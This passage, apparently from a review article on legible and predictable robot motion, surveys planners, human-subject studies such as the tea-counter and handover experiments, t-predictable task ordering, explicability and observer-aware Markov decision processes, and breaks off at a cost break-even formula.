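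People made the example movements by remote control, 200 with a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks and 100 with a real arm. The researchers no longer had to write down C or compute V_G. Instead, the method assumes that observers expect the robot to move as the demonstrators did. This may be better than assuming they expect a straight line, or worse if the demonstrators were struggling with the controls.

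Bronars and colleagues scored the results automatically by how far the hand stayed from the rival block, giving early moments the most weight. On a scale where 1 is the most legible example in the training data, the simulated arm scored 1.14, against 0.77 for the same model without steering. The real arm scored 0.68 with steering and 0.42 without, and reached the right block just as often either way. But the method can't do much without good examples. In the hardest of three longer kitchen tasks, a legible robot would have gone first to the object that revealed its goal. No demonstrator had done so, and the model scored 0.26, whereas going there first would have scored 0.73.

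A robot doesn't always need to make its goal as clear as possible. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* describes a model with a dial that runs from −1 (ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (highly legible). The model is trained on computer-generated curves, ranked by a score that treats each position of the robot's hand as evidence for whichever goal is closer. When the goals are equally far from the start, this is much the same calculation as with squared speed. Because the dial settings are ranks, 0 means the middle of the ranking, which may not be the path people expect. In simulation, the score changed smoothly with the dial, and at the highest setting the model roughly matched the Legibility Diffuser.

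Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, made the robot's style of movement depend on the scene. They first trained a general model on 200 simulated movements for each of two tasks, an arm reaching for blocks and a wheeled robot driving to a spot in a room. The movements were again computer-generated curves, some nearly straight and some strongly bent. The researchers then froze this model and trained two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the movements and one on the most efficient fifth. Before the robot moves, the system draws an ellipse along the line from the robot to its target. If another goal lies inside the ellipse, the system uses the legible add-on, and otherwise it uses the efficient one.

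For the arm, the scores came out as follows. They run roughly from 0 to 1, the range found in the training movements.

| Model | Distance from rival, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, clear scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Style chosen by scene | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The Legibility Diffuser stays furthest from the rival goal but takes long detours even when the intended goal is obvious. The newer model exaggerates less and takes detours only in ambiguous scenes. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran it on a real arm, where it took about 5 seconds to compute a movement, far too slow for the joystick task.

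None of these three diffusion models has been tested with human observers, and people did not supply the training movements for the two newer ones. The designers no longer specify C, but they still list the goals and use a formula to decide which movements count as legible. That formula can be cruder than the one it replaces. Suppose the hand in the worked example first backed straight away from both goals. Under Bayes' rule, the probability would stay at 0.5, because the retreat lengthens both trips equally. But the distance score that Bronars and colleagues introduced, and that Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also use, would keep rising as the hand retreated, even though a person at the counter could not tell which cup the robot was going to reach for.

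## Do people guess the goal sooner, and do they work better with such a robot?

A planner's legibility score is a prediction of how soon people will guess the robot's goal, so researchers have to test it on people. In simple scenes, people often guess the goal sooner when the robot moves legibly, though the gain varies between studies. There is less evidence that the person and the robot finish shared work sooner, but people tend to prefer working with the legible robot.

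### Guessing from a video

Dragan and Srinivasa began with an online experiment, first published in 2013, in which 432 people watched videos of reaches toward one of two objects that stood close together. Some people saw a moving dot, some saw a human arm, and some saw HERB, a two-armed robot on a mobile base. For each of these, the researchers made one path that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility, and they kept everything else as similar as they could. HERB's timing, elbow and fingers were the same in both videos, and the human's head was out of the picture so that viewers couldn't follow its gaze.

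Separate groups judged predictability and legibility. In the predictability groups, people knew the goal and at first saw only the starting position. They drew the path they expected, then watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. Each person saw both paths. In the legibility groups, each person watched a single video without knowing the goal and stopped it as soon as they could tell which object the hand was reaching for. Wrong guesses scored 0, and correct guesses scored higher the earlier they came.

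The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, both well above the 2.5 expected from someone guessing at random at a random moment. The difference between the paths was statistically significant, but the type of path accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in scores. Scores varied far more among people who watched the same video than between the two types of path. The formula hadn't predicted a large difference for HERB either, since its legible path had a legibility score of 0.67 and its predictable path 0.63.

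The gain was clearest for the dot and for HERB. People who watched the human arm's exaggerated reach mostly guessed correctly but took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa think people know human reaching so well that even a slightly odd movement makes them less sure. A robot may be able to exaggerate more, within limits.

### What people expected of HERB

On average, people rated the predictable path 0.8 points closer to their expectations than the legible one. This difference came from the dot and the human arm. For HERB, the legible path matched people's expectations at least as well as the straight, predictable one. In the drawings, too, people expected a straight line for the dot and the human arm, but for HERB some drew a straight line and others a curve much like the legible path.

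To find out why, the researchers asked five more people, none with a technical background, how they thought HERB would reach for the object. They got five different answers:

- The hand would come in from the right, because it was so big that it might knock over the other object.
- It would come in from the right, because a robot would be more careful than a person.
- It would move one joint at a time, along two straight segments, because the arm was not flexible enough for a natural reach.
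- It would grasp the bottle from above, because that suited HERB's hand better.
- It would push against the other object for support.

A planner with a single cost function cannot match all of these expectations, which is a serious problem for predictability. Legibility seems to depend less on exactly what people expect. HERB's legible path helped viewers guess the goal even though the cost function had failed to capture what people expected. Someone who expects a straight reach and someone who expects the hand to steer clear of the other object would both find a swing to the right stranger for the left-hand object than for the right-hand one.

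This fits the claim that the ordinary assumption of efficiency is enough for a newcomer, but the evidence is indirect. Different people took part in the two halves of the experiment, so nobody knows how well those with more unusual expectations would have guessed the goal.

### From watching to working

People watching a video have nothing else to do. They see the arm from a fixed camera position, and a wrong guess has no consequences. The researchers had also slowed this video down. Such an experiment can include hundreds of people and show whether a path distinguishes two goals for an attentive viewer, but not whether someone busy with tea bags would notice the difference or start work based on an early guess.

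Results can differ when people watch a robot in person rather than on video. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested a mobile robot that signaled either with lights or through a small humanoid on top that gestured and spoke. The messages included "I am about to turn" and "something has gone wrong". The researchers showed videos of the robot to 97 people in an online survey and recruited 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich to watch it live. Online viewers interpreted 65 percent of the messages correctly on average, compared with 35 percent for museum visitors.

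The robot's signals were not arm movements, so a legible reach would not necessarily lose as much. The conditions also differed, since online viewers could replay each video, while the museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30 and from different angles. But people at a real tea counter can't replay a reach either, and they don't always stand in the best place to see it. Results from videos may therefore overstate how well people can read a robot at work.

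### Making tea with the robot

In the tea-order experiment by Dragan and colleagues, people had to act on their guesses about the robot's goal. The 18 participants came from the local community, and only five had a technical background. For each order, the robot fetched one of four colored cups, the participant fetched the matching ingredients, and both put their items on a tray.

Each round had four orders. Participants knew the robot would fetch the two front cups first and then the two back ones, so they had to work out its goal only in the first and third orders. The third order was the harder test because the back cups were closer together than the front ones and farther from the robot.

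Each participant did one round with each type of motion (functional, predictable and legible), in an order that varied from person to person. The researchers told participants only that they were trying three "programs", so that they would not look specifically for differences in movement. The robot had moved predictably in the practice round.

Because the functional planner is partly random, Dragan and colleagues generated several paths to each cup and picked the one with the lowest legibility score. The results therefore show how confusing functional motion can be, but it may usually be less confusing. The researchers also gave all the movements the same duration, so the experiment didn't account for the extra time that the longer legible paths would have taken at the same speed.

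The main measure was coordination time, the time from when the robot started moving until the person correctly inferred its goal. Participants had to say the color aloud, but reaching for the right ingredients first also counted. Coordination took longest with functional motion, and one participant called out "Wait for me!" while hurrying to catch up. Coordination time was 33 percent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion.

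Legible motion did not clearly shorten the person's whole task, which ended when the last ingredient touched the tray. Fifteen of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was small enough to be due to chance. People took slightly longer to gather the ingredients when the robot moved legibly. In the video recordings, some who had correctly guessed the cup early did not yet rely on their guess, and they hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. They might have stopped checking after a week at the counter, but each participant did only one round with legible motion.

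Participants could not have sped up the order much, because the robot usually took longer on its part than they did on theirs. Ingredients placed on the tray a few seconds earlier would have sat there until the cup arrived.

Switching from functional to predictable motion helped more than switching from predictable to legible motion. The first change shortened both the coordination time and the person's total task time, and participants rated the robot higher on every scale, including trust and safety. They mostly rated the legible robot higher than the predictable one, but the differences were not significant. When they had to choose, 12 of the 18 participants preferred the legible robot.

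Participants gave the legible robot 6.61 out of 7 for how easy it was to predict which cup it was reaching for, compared with 6 for the predictable robot. But they were only slightly more likely to think it could reason about how to make prediction easier for them (5.27 compared with 5.11). Most of them therefore coordinated faster without believing much more strongly that the robot was thinking about them, as one-sided modeling would predict. A few noticed that the robot was exaggerating its movement, and one said the start of it was almost like pointing.

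People had more elaborate theories about the functional motion, which the planner had produced only by connecting randomly sampled arm positions. Some thought the robot was searching for a cup, and others thought it had its own agenda or had tricked them. When the movement was hard to interpret, these participants came up with their own incorrect models of the robot.

### Why people called the legible motion predictable

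The participants also rated how well each reach matched what they expected. They tended to rate the legible motion higher, although the predictable motion should have scored better. Some described the legible motion as natural or direct. Some called the predictable reach inefficient, or said incorrectly that it had started toward the wrong cup.

Across all three kinds of motion, ratings for legibility and predictability had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. People probably confused the two properties less than this number suggests, because the functional motion received low ratings for both. That would have produced a fairly high correlation even if people had told the other two motions apart.

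Dragan and colleagues think the participants were rationalizing: the legible motion made the job easier, so afterwards it seemed like the motion they would have expected all along. To test this, the researchers ran an online follow-up with 16 people who did not have to infer a goal. They saw a reach from the practice round and imagined how the robot would reach for the cup in the test order. Then they watched the predictable and the legible reach and chose the one closer to what they had imagined. They chose the predictable motion about 70 percent of the time.

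This support is modest, since the reported significance level matches 22 out of 32 choices, with two choices per person, in a one-sided test for the expected preference. The follow-up also changed more than one thing at a time, since these people watched videos and never worked with the robot. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it implies that asking people after a shift whether the robot moved as they expected is a poor way to measure predictability. Researchers have to ask people for their expectations before the robot moves, as Dragan and Srinivasa did in 2013.

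People in the follow-up also had different expectations of HERB from the viewers in 2013, who had been just as ready to expect a curve as a straight reach. One possible reason is that the people in the follow-up had already watched the robot make a predictable reach, and a single example may be enough to change what a newcomer expects.

### Does the gain hold up in later studies?

Later experiments with physical robots only partly reproduced the gain. In *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) used the same legibility formula in a pouring task. A robot and a student each picked up a cup, and both had to empty their cups into the same bin. The robot chose one of two bins, and the student had to infer which one from its arm movement. In half the conditions, the robot also tried to predict which cup the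 student was reaching for.

The 18 students tended to start moving toward the bin sooner when the robot's motion was legible, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also rated the teamwork as more fluent and the robot as more capable when its motion was legible. Fourteen thought one of the four versions of the robot was clearly the best, and 11 of those 14 chose a version with legible motion.

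Chang and colleagues may have missed some of the benefit because they recorded only when the student's cup began to move. Many students waited to pour at the same moment as the robot instead of trying to finish quickly, so they may have known the right bin early and still not moved. At the tea counter, by contrast, people said the color aloud, which showed when they knew the goal even if they had not yet acted on it.

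*Me and You Together* (Faria, Silva and colleagues, 2017) tested legible motion on several people at once. A two-armed Baxter robot poured water for 33 people in groups of three. Each person held a cup and had to work out whether they were next, then either help the robot or move their cup out of the way. The robot used direct movements in one round and wide, legible ones in another. In a third, "hybrid" round, it chose between the two for each pour. It moved directly when other cups were close around the target or on the side the arm was coming from, and swung wide when it could approach from a side with no other cups.

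| Motion | Median time to realize "it's serving me" | Median time to realize "it's serving someone else" | Movements that misled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.63 s | 2.66 s | 6 of 33 |
| Legible | 3.00 s | 1.59 s | 1 of 33 |
| Hybrid | 1.70 s | 1.11 s | none of 33 |

Neither reaction time differed significantly between predictable and legible motion. Both were significantly shorter with the hybrid motion than with either of the others. Errors differed in the same direction, but not significantly. A wide swing away from one person's cup may bring the arm closer to another's, which would explain why always exaggerating the motion did not help.

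This null result isn't direct evidence against the legibility formula, because Faria and colleagues did not use it. They taught the robot both kinds of movement by guiding its arm by hand. The formula would have kept the robot's path to a middle cup straight without a separate rule. The study does show that always swinging wide is not the same as being legible.

In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (Busch, Grizou and colleagues, 2017), a humanoid robot learned legible motion by trial and error, without any formula for legibility. The robot reached for one of several colored buttons while a person tried to press a button of the same color as soon as they felt sure of the robot's goal. The researchers rewarded the robot when the pair finished quickly and correctly. Grizou explains that this indirectly rewards the robot for making its goal clear, because the person can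 then start earlier.

The robot's movements became more legible even though the researchers had not given it a model of what observers expect. In this task, an earlier guess evidently did help the pair finish sooner. The person only had to press one button, whereas the tea makers had several things to collect and time to look back. Across the 30 participants, movements that the robot had learned with one person were also easier for others to read, although how well they carried over depended on how the learning program represented the movements.

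In a 2026 test by Liu and colleagues, people steered a real robot arm toward one of two boxes 8 centimeters apart. When the robot's assistance was legible, their average effort on the controls fell by 27 percent. They also rated its behavior as more intuitive, at 8.3 out of 10 compared with 5.1.

However, each reach took 12 percent longer, at 11.1 seconds compared with 9.9. The effort figure is an average over the movement, so the longer reaches offset part of the gain, and total effort per reach fell by only about 18 percent. The users apparently let the robot do more of the work once they could see from its movement that it was heading for the right box. This changed how they worked with the robot, but they knew the goal all along, so the result does not show whether someone who didn't know it would guess it sooner.

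### Crowded tables

Most of these experiments had only two or three plausible goals. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch Baxter robots reach for an object on a table with either five evenly spaced objects or 20 bunched together. The arm paused partway, and people ranked up to five guesses about which object it was going for.

The robots used two legible planners. One kept the hand high until it was above the target and then lowered it. The other moved the hand as if the target attracted it and every other object repelled it. With five objects, people did about equally well with both planners. With 20, their first guesses were much farther from the correct object whichever planner the robot used, especially early in the reach. People did better with the attract-and-repel planner in that case, but they were still unsure after the first part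 of its movement.

Some of this decline must come from having 20 objects to choose from instead of five. The study also didn't compare legible motion with a direct reach, so it does not show whether legible motion still helps on a crowded table. Many participants found the sharp turns confusing, and some asked for straight lines. A planner that steers around one object after another can produce a path that is hard to interpret as a reach for any one object.

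Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues also suggest testing people trained to work with the robot separately from untrained people. A trained coworker might do well with any consistent movement, even one that means nothing to a newcomer. If so, a robot could seem easy to read in a study of experienced staff because they have learned a model of it.

### When the person has to be quick

Guessing the goal sooner should matter most when the robot does not wait. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, Keenan and Dessing (2025) tested such a handover in virtual reality. People used a hand-held grabber to take a peg from a simulated robot arm. The arm brought the peg forward in 1.2 seconds, held it still for about half a second, and then withdrew. To get the peg, people had to hold the grabber at nearly the same angle as the peg.

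The researchers varied when the arm turned the peg to its final angle. People took longer to reach the peg and missed it more often when the arm turned it only in the second half of the movement than when the arm turned it gradually throughout or before moving forward. Turning the peg before moving forward had no clear advantage over turning it gradually. People seemed to need to see the final angle only early enough to adjust their hand.

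People could see the angle directly instead of having to infer a goal from a bent path, so this experiment tests the value of early information, not legible motion itself. Only 24 people took part, and the researchers excluded five who had missed the peg in more than half of the trials.

In another experiment by Keenan and Dessing, people started sooner and moved more directly when the robot moved first than when it waited for them. They did about as well when the robot followed their hand and brought the peg to wherever they reached. In that case they didn't need to predict where the handover would happen, because they chose the place themselves.

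People also did better when the arm slowed down gradually before stopping. They got the grabber closer to the peg and needed less time for final adjustments than when the arm moved at constant speed or kept accelerating. The usual legibility score gives this part of the reach the least weight, even though a person who has known for a full second which peg is the target can still fumble it if the arm arrives too fast.

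## Can a robot order its tasks so that people can foresee the rest?

A person can know a robot's goal and still not know what it will do next. Suppose a robot has to collect the used cups from all five tables in a tearoom, and a person has to take the plates off each table before the robot gets there. Legible motion would show the person which table the robot is heading for now, but to stay ahead of it, they also need to know which tables come after that.

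The robot can visit the tables in any order, so its planner can pick one that people can easily foresee. In 2018, Fisac and colleagues named this property t-predictability, meaning how well an observer who knows the overall task can foresee the rest of a plan after seeing its first t actions. A planner for legible motion has a fixed goal and looks for a motion that reveals it. A planner for t-predictability chooses both the beginning and the end of the plan, so it looks for an ending that people can easily guess from the beginning.

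### A first stop that gives away the rest

The formula uses the same exponential as the one for legible motion:

t-predictability = P(remaining actions | start, task, first t actions) = exp(−β × C(remaining actions)) / Σ exp(−β × C(r))

The sum runs over every remainder r that would complete the task. A plan scores well if its own remainder has a low cost and all the others have clearly higher costs. When t is 0, the formula gives the ordinary predictability of the whole plan.

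In the tearoom, three tables are in a row by the window, 3 meters apart. A fourth table, in the center of the room, is 4 meters in front of the middle window table, and a fifth, by the door, is 4 meters farther from the window. The robot starts 4 meters to the left of the point halfway between the center and door tables. If C is the length of the route and β is 1 per meter, the best plans for t = 0, 1 and 2 are as follows.

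| Stops the planner assumes the person has seen | Order of tables | Length | Chance of foreseeing the rest at the start | After one stop | After two stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | door, center, left window, middle window, right window | 19.5 m | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| One | left window, middle window, right window, center, door | 21.1 m | 7% | 82% | 95% |
| Two | left window, right window, middle window, center, door | 23.1 m | 1% | 11% | 97% |

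The shortest route is ambiguous because the robot, coming from the center table, can clear the window row equally well in either direction, and seeing a second stop hardly helps people predict the rest. Starting at the left window table makes the route 8 percent longer but easier to predict. From there the robot can clear the tables along the window and come back through the center to the door, and any other order would add at least 2 meters.

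On the third route, the robot drives from the left window table past the middle one, clears the right one, and then comes back to the middle one. This adds another 2 meters and raises the chance after two stops only from 95 to 97 percent. Someone who has seen only one stop will almost certainly guess wrong. The formula allows this detour because the cost of the first t actions is the same for every possible remainder, so it cancels. For the same reason, starting at the right window table would score as well as starting at the left one, even though it adds about 3 meters. A designer who cares about route length has to add it to the formula separately.

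The number of terms in the sum also grows quickly, since ten remaining tables can be visited in more than 3.6 million orders. Fisac and colleagues therefore include only the most efficient orders, because inefficient ones contribute almost nothing. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut led to the same plan as the full sum 242 times for t = 1 and 263 times for t = 2. Where the plans differed, the shortcut's plan still averaged 99 percent of the best possible score.

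The same idea applies to a single movement. If a robot can reach its destination through a wide passage or a narrow one, taking the narrow one makes the rest of its path easier to foresee because fewer alternatives remain.

### Two tests with people

To test whether people foresee such plans, Fisac and colleagues ran an online experiment with 200 participants. Each participant watched three robots, one for each value of t from 0 to 2, on maps with five or six targets. Some participants predicted the order before seeing any stops, some after seeing one, and some after seeing two.

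The model's predicted chance of success had a correlation of 0.87 with people's actual accuracy. The researchers had set β to 1 beforehand instead of fitting it to the answers. People were most accurate when the planner assumed the number of stops they actually saw. With two stops, however, the 2-predictable robot's advantage over the 1-predictable one was not statistically significant. People predicted the shortest route about as well after one stop as after two.

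The participants had first practiced by planning the quickest route for a cartoon person, so they more or less knew what cost function to use. After every guess they saw the robot finish its route, so over 15 maps they could also learn each robot's habits. The researchers had also picked maps on which the three planners chose different orders and the gain should be large. In about a third of the 270 random layouts, at least two of the planners had chosen the same order.

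People who saw two stops tended to predict the 2-predictable robot more accurately than the 1-predictable one, but they liked it no better. Some found it easy to predict, while others complained about its "weird starting points". Among those who saw fewer than two stops, one suspected it of trying to trip them up, and another wanted to beat it against a wall. The shortest-route robot also annoyed people who had to predict it after a stop or two, and one compared it to a dysfunctional computer. A robot's early actions evidently have to make some sense when people see them, not just in hindsight. Fisac and colleagues suggest optimizing a weighted mix of several values of t.

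Fourteen people took part in the second experiment, in a laboratory. A wheeled robot drove to five "power sources" projected on the floor and switched them off. Each participant used a phone to steer a small toy robot, which had to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth sources before the larger robot arrived. Participants therefore had to work out the larger robot's order early enough to act on it. Each did four rounds with the shortest-route planner and four with the 1-predictable one.

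In this task, the person's guess decided whether the pair succeeded. People completed it significantly more often with the 1-predictable robot, and they jammed the sensors in the right order more often. Twelve of the 14 preferred that robot. The layouts were a fairer test than those online, because the researchers balanced maps that had favored the 1-predictable robot with maps that had favored the shortest route or neither. The size of the benefit remains uncertain because the study had so few people and only four maps.

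The person still has to find a good route through the remaining stops, using the robot's idea of what makes a route good, whereas at the tea counter they only had to compare a few cups. Fisac and colleagues expect β to fall as tasks get harder, meaning that people will be less sure which order is best. The planner makes the person's problem easier by leaving stops whose best order is obvious.

### When people can't see the point of an action

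A person can foresee a robot's plan and still find it senseless. A robot that has to darken a room might lower the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If it cannot easily cross the room, breaking the bulbs could even take the least effort. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce explicability, which is how well a plan fits the observer's understanding of what the robot can do and should be doing.

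A planner could compute explicability directly if it knew that understanding. Zhang and colleagues assume that it doesn't, and learn from people's labels instead. Someone who knows the robot's goal watches a plan one action at a time and labels each action with the task it seems to serve. If they can't see what an action is for, they leave the label empty. The explicability score is then

Explicability = number of actions with a label / number of actions in the plan

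In one example, a rover has to put a box into storage and observe two marked locations. It drives to a box and picks it up, and the viewer labels both actions "collect". The viewer now expects the rover to go to the storage area, but it drives toward one of the marked locations. This is surprising, but the viewer can still label it "observe". Then the rover turns around and drives back without having observed anything. The viewer has no label for that action, so the score so far is 3 out of 4.

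Zhang and colleagues use plans labeled in this way to train a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels the items in a sequence while taking their neighbors into account. It predicts how a person would label a new plan, and the planner uses these predictions to guide its search. This method spares designers from writing down what people expect, but it requires labeled examples from the kind of work the robot will do.

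The researchers tested this with a robot arm that built towers from light and heavy blocks. The blocks looked the same to people, but the robot could tell them apart, and lifting a heavy one took more effort. In one case, the plan that took the least effort was to leave the heavy block in place and build on top of it, which required extra moves with the light ones. A person who doesn't know about the weights sees only the extra moves. In the explicable plan, the robot lifted the heavy block instead.

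Thirteen people watched videos of both kinds of plan for eight towers and labeled every action. They found a purpose for 97 percent of the actions in the explicable plans and 78 percent in the most efficient ones. They also rated the explicable plans easier to understand, at 9.65 out of 10 compared with 6.92. The test used only cases where the most efficient plan was likely to confuse people, and all the tasks were of one simple kind. Within those limits, labeled plans for just 23 towers were enough for the model to learn what people would find odd.

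The viewers didn't need to know about the weights, because the robot behaved as if all the blocks were equally light. This saves them from learning about the robot, but they also never find out about the weights. If the arm didn't lift a block, they wouldn't know why.

### How the three properties can disagree

The shortest route through the tearoom is explicable, because someone who knew the task would expect it. It can also be legible. If the person doesn't know whether the robot has to clear all five tables or only the three by the window, they can tell which once it makes its first stop at the door. But the route isn't very predictable, because after that stop the person has only a 41 percent chance of foreseeing the rest.

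Starting at the left window table has the opposite effect. It makes the rest of the plan fairly obvious to someone who knows that the robot has to clear all five tables, but it misleads someone who doesn't. With the same β, a robot that had to clear only the window tables would start there 93 percent of the time, while one that had to clear all five would do so only 9 percent of the time. If the person initially thought the two tasks equally likely, their confidence in the correct one would drop from 50 percent to 9.

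How explicable that second route is depends on the measure. It would get the highest score by Zhang and colleagues' count, because every stop clears a table. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, instead measure how far a plan is from the nearest plan the person expects, for instance in cost. The second route would score lower by that measure because it is longer.

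Their book also gives an example of a plan that is predictable but not explicable. A robot that cannot drive backward takes a roundabout path to its goal because its arm might hit a wall on the direct one. An observer can soon see how the path will continue, but not why the robot chose it. An observer who knew about the arm would not find the path strange. Explicability depends most directly on what the person knows about the robot, whereas legibility and predictability can suffer even when the person knows everything except the goal or the chosen order.

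### When an action may fail

All these plans assume that every action works. If a robot sometimes drops a block, it needs a policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions. A policy specifies what to do in every situation that might arise. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

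In *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (2021), Miura and Zilberstein let the reward depend on what an observer would believe. In their observer-aware Markov decision process, the planner maximizes

E[Σ γ^t × R(s_t, a_t, b_t)]

where s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action, and b_t is the observer's estimated belief about the robot's goal or abilities, usually updated by Bayes' rule. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count less. For legibility, R is higher the closer the belief comes to certainty about the true goal. For explicability, the observer also considers the possibility that the robot is acting at random, and R penalizes belief in that possibility.

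In one of their simulations, a robot has to stack lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS, and each block it puts down has a 10 percent chance of falling. The most efficient first move is to take the S off the pile, but that fits both words. A robot that has to spell ARMS legibly first puts the R on the A, which signals ARMS because it makes RAMS harder to build. In a maze, a robot following the legible policy took a detour away from the wrong goal. This also made it look more like a robot wandering at random, so the detour shrank when Miura and Zilberstein rewarded explicability as well.

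Such policies are hard to compute. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward depends only on the current state and action, and standard algorithms rely on this. Here the reward also depends on the observer's belief, which depends on everything the robot has done so far. Miura and Zilberstein proved that, for an observer who updates by Bayes' rule, deciding whether any policy can reach a given total reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. Even if every action succeeds and the robot must always do the same thing in the same state, finding the best policy is still NP-hard.

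One-sided modeling keeps the problem from being even harder. Miura and Zilberstein start from a more general model in which each side can hold beliefs about the other's beliefs. Researchers consider the complexity of that model doubly exponential. Miura and Zilberstein simplify it by assuming that the observer only watches, that both sides see everything, and that the robot knows how the observer draws conclusions. If the observer reacts to the robot or looks away, the simpler model no longer quite applies.

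These results describe the worst case, and approximate methods can still do well. On some of Miura and Zilberstein's test problems, an exact search exceeded its limit of one hour or 2 gigabytes of memory. A method that tries many random continuations improved on the ordinary policy in every problem except one, where the ordinary policy was already the most explicable. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) added algorithms with guarantees on the quality of the result. None of this work shows whether people understand the robot better, since the 2021 experiments used only simulated observers.

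Another way to make the problem easier is to have the modeled observer forget the past. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, use a reward that looks at one action at a time:

R(state, action) = P(true goal | state, action)

An action earns a high reward if it makes more sense for the true goal than for the other possible goals. Because this reward doesn't depend on earlier actions, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again, and the best policy can be computed in time polynomial in the number of states. But people do remember earlier actions, and the planner ignores this, so the robot will keep putting effort into showing its goal even after it has made the goal clear.

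Faria and colleagues tested the idea in simulated teams of two. The leader knew the order in which to collect six pieces of food on a grid, and the follower had to infer each target, because it took both of them to pick up a piece. They ran 250 simulations for each of seven grid sizes. Teams with a legible leader needed the same number of steps as teams with an ordinary, efficient leader, or fewer. But the follower was a program that inferred goals by Bayes' rule, much as the planner assumes an observer does, so a distracted person might benefit less from legible actions.

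### When the person sees only part of the work

People often see only part of what a robot does. For such cases, Sreedharan and colleagues describe controlled observability planning, a method that Kulkarni and others developed in 2019. The planner uses a model of which actions look the same to the observer. To make the goal legible, it searches for a plan that reaches the true goal while producing observations consistent with at most j of the candidate goals. If the observer already knows the goal, the planner can search for a plan whose observations fit only similar plans, so that even a wrong guess is close to the robot's actual plan.

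In one example, a robot manages cargo at a port. The supervisor knows which crates were there in the morning, but the sensors show only that a crate went onto the ship or that new cargo arrived. If the robot loads the ship first, the supervisor can work out from the inventory which crate it loaded. If the new cargo arrives first, the loaded crate could be any of several. Both orders take the same amount of work, so the robot can choose the one that is easier to follow. But the method assumes that the observer draws conclusions only after the plan is finished. This suits a supervisor who reads a log in the evening better than a coworker who has to decide where to go next.

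Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, consider an observer who draws conclusions while the robot is acting. They extend Miura and Zilberstein's model so that the robot chooses its actions partly based on when the observer can see it. The problem remains PSPACE-complete. In a simulated maze with only one visible row, a robot heading for the left-hand goal went to the leftmost visible square and then stepped in and out of view several times before moving on, and each appearance made the modeled observer more certain of the goal.

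A real person might think the robot in the maze was stuck. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the action that got no label was the rover driving back the way it had come. The modeled observer in the maze could not conclude that the robot was stuck, because the legibility reward considered only which goal the robot was pursuing, not whether it was behaving sensibly.

Rewarding predictability can go wrong in a similar way. Lepers and colleagues define predictability at each step as the chance that the observer correctly guesses the robot's next action. When this was the only reward, their robot kept choosing "down" somewhere out of sight. The observer guessed correctly every time, but the robot never reached its goal. Adding a small penalty for each step solved the problem.

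Most of these methods need specialized planners, which may put off engineers who already have a working one. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) uses standard planning software instead. For each candidate goal, the software computes the lowest-cost plan and the lowest-cost plan that includes the actions the observer has seen. The first cost divided by the second is 1 if those actions are an efficient start toward that goal, and less if they are a detour. The method treats the goals with the highest ratios as the observer's most likely guesses.

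Because the measure is a ratio, the same detour lowers it less in a long plan. Two wasted steps lower the ratio to 0.83 when the shortest plan takes 10 steps, but only to 0.98 when it takes 100. Persiani and Hellström ran benchmarks on several standard planning problems, without human observers. More legible plans were generally less efficient, and some problems left much less room for improvement than others.

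The method makes these calculations in the observer's model of the robot's abilities, which may differ from the robot's own. It also assumes that every plan the robot can make has exactly one counterpart in the observer's model. This assumption holds for the block tower, where people know which moves the robot can make and only get their costs wrong. It would not hold if the robot paused to recalibrate a joint and the person didn't know that robots do this.

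## What does readable behavior cost, and when is it cheaper to tell people?

A readable robot usually does extra work so that the person can do less. Whether this helps the pair depends on how much time each of them loses or saves, and on whether a word, a light or a display would do the same job with less work.

### What the robot pays and the person saves

If the arm at the tea counter takes a path 7 percent longer than the direct one, it either arrives later or moves 7 percent faster, which raises its kinetic energy by about 14 percent. In Liu and colleagues' joystick study, legible assistance made the average reach take 12 percent longer, and the reported test statistic implies that reaches took longer for all 15 participants. Liu and colleagues consider this acceptable for people with motor impairments, who may care more about effort than about an extra second.

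The planner also needs time to find the path. The search takes almost no time when a simple formula gives the most efficient path to each goal, but obstacles or a slow learned model can add seconds. The person won't notice the delay if the robot plans its next reach while putting down the previous cup.

An ambiguous movement makes the person wait, hesitate or start on the wrong thing. Engineers can easily overlook these effects if they measure only the robot. For example, they would count a direct reach as efficient even if the person spent half of it getting out the wrong tea.

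### A break-even condition

Let Δ be the extra time the robot needs for a legible movement, including any planning that holds it up. The time the person saves is

S = u × (t_direct − t_legible) + (p_direct − p_legible) × w

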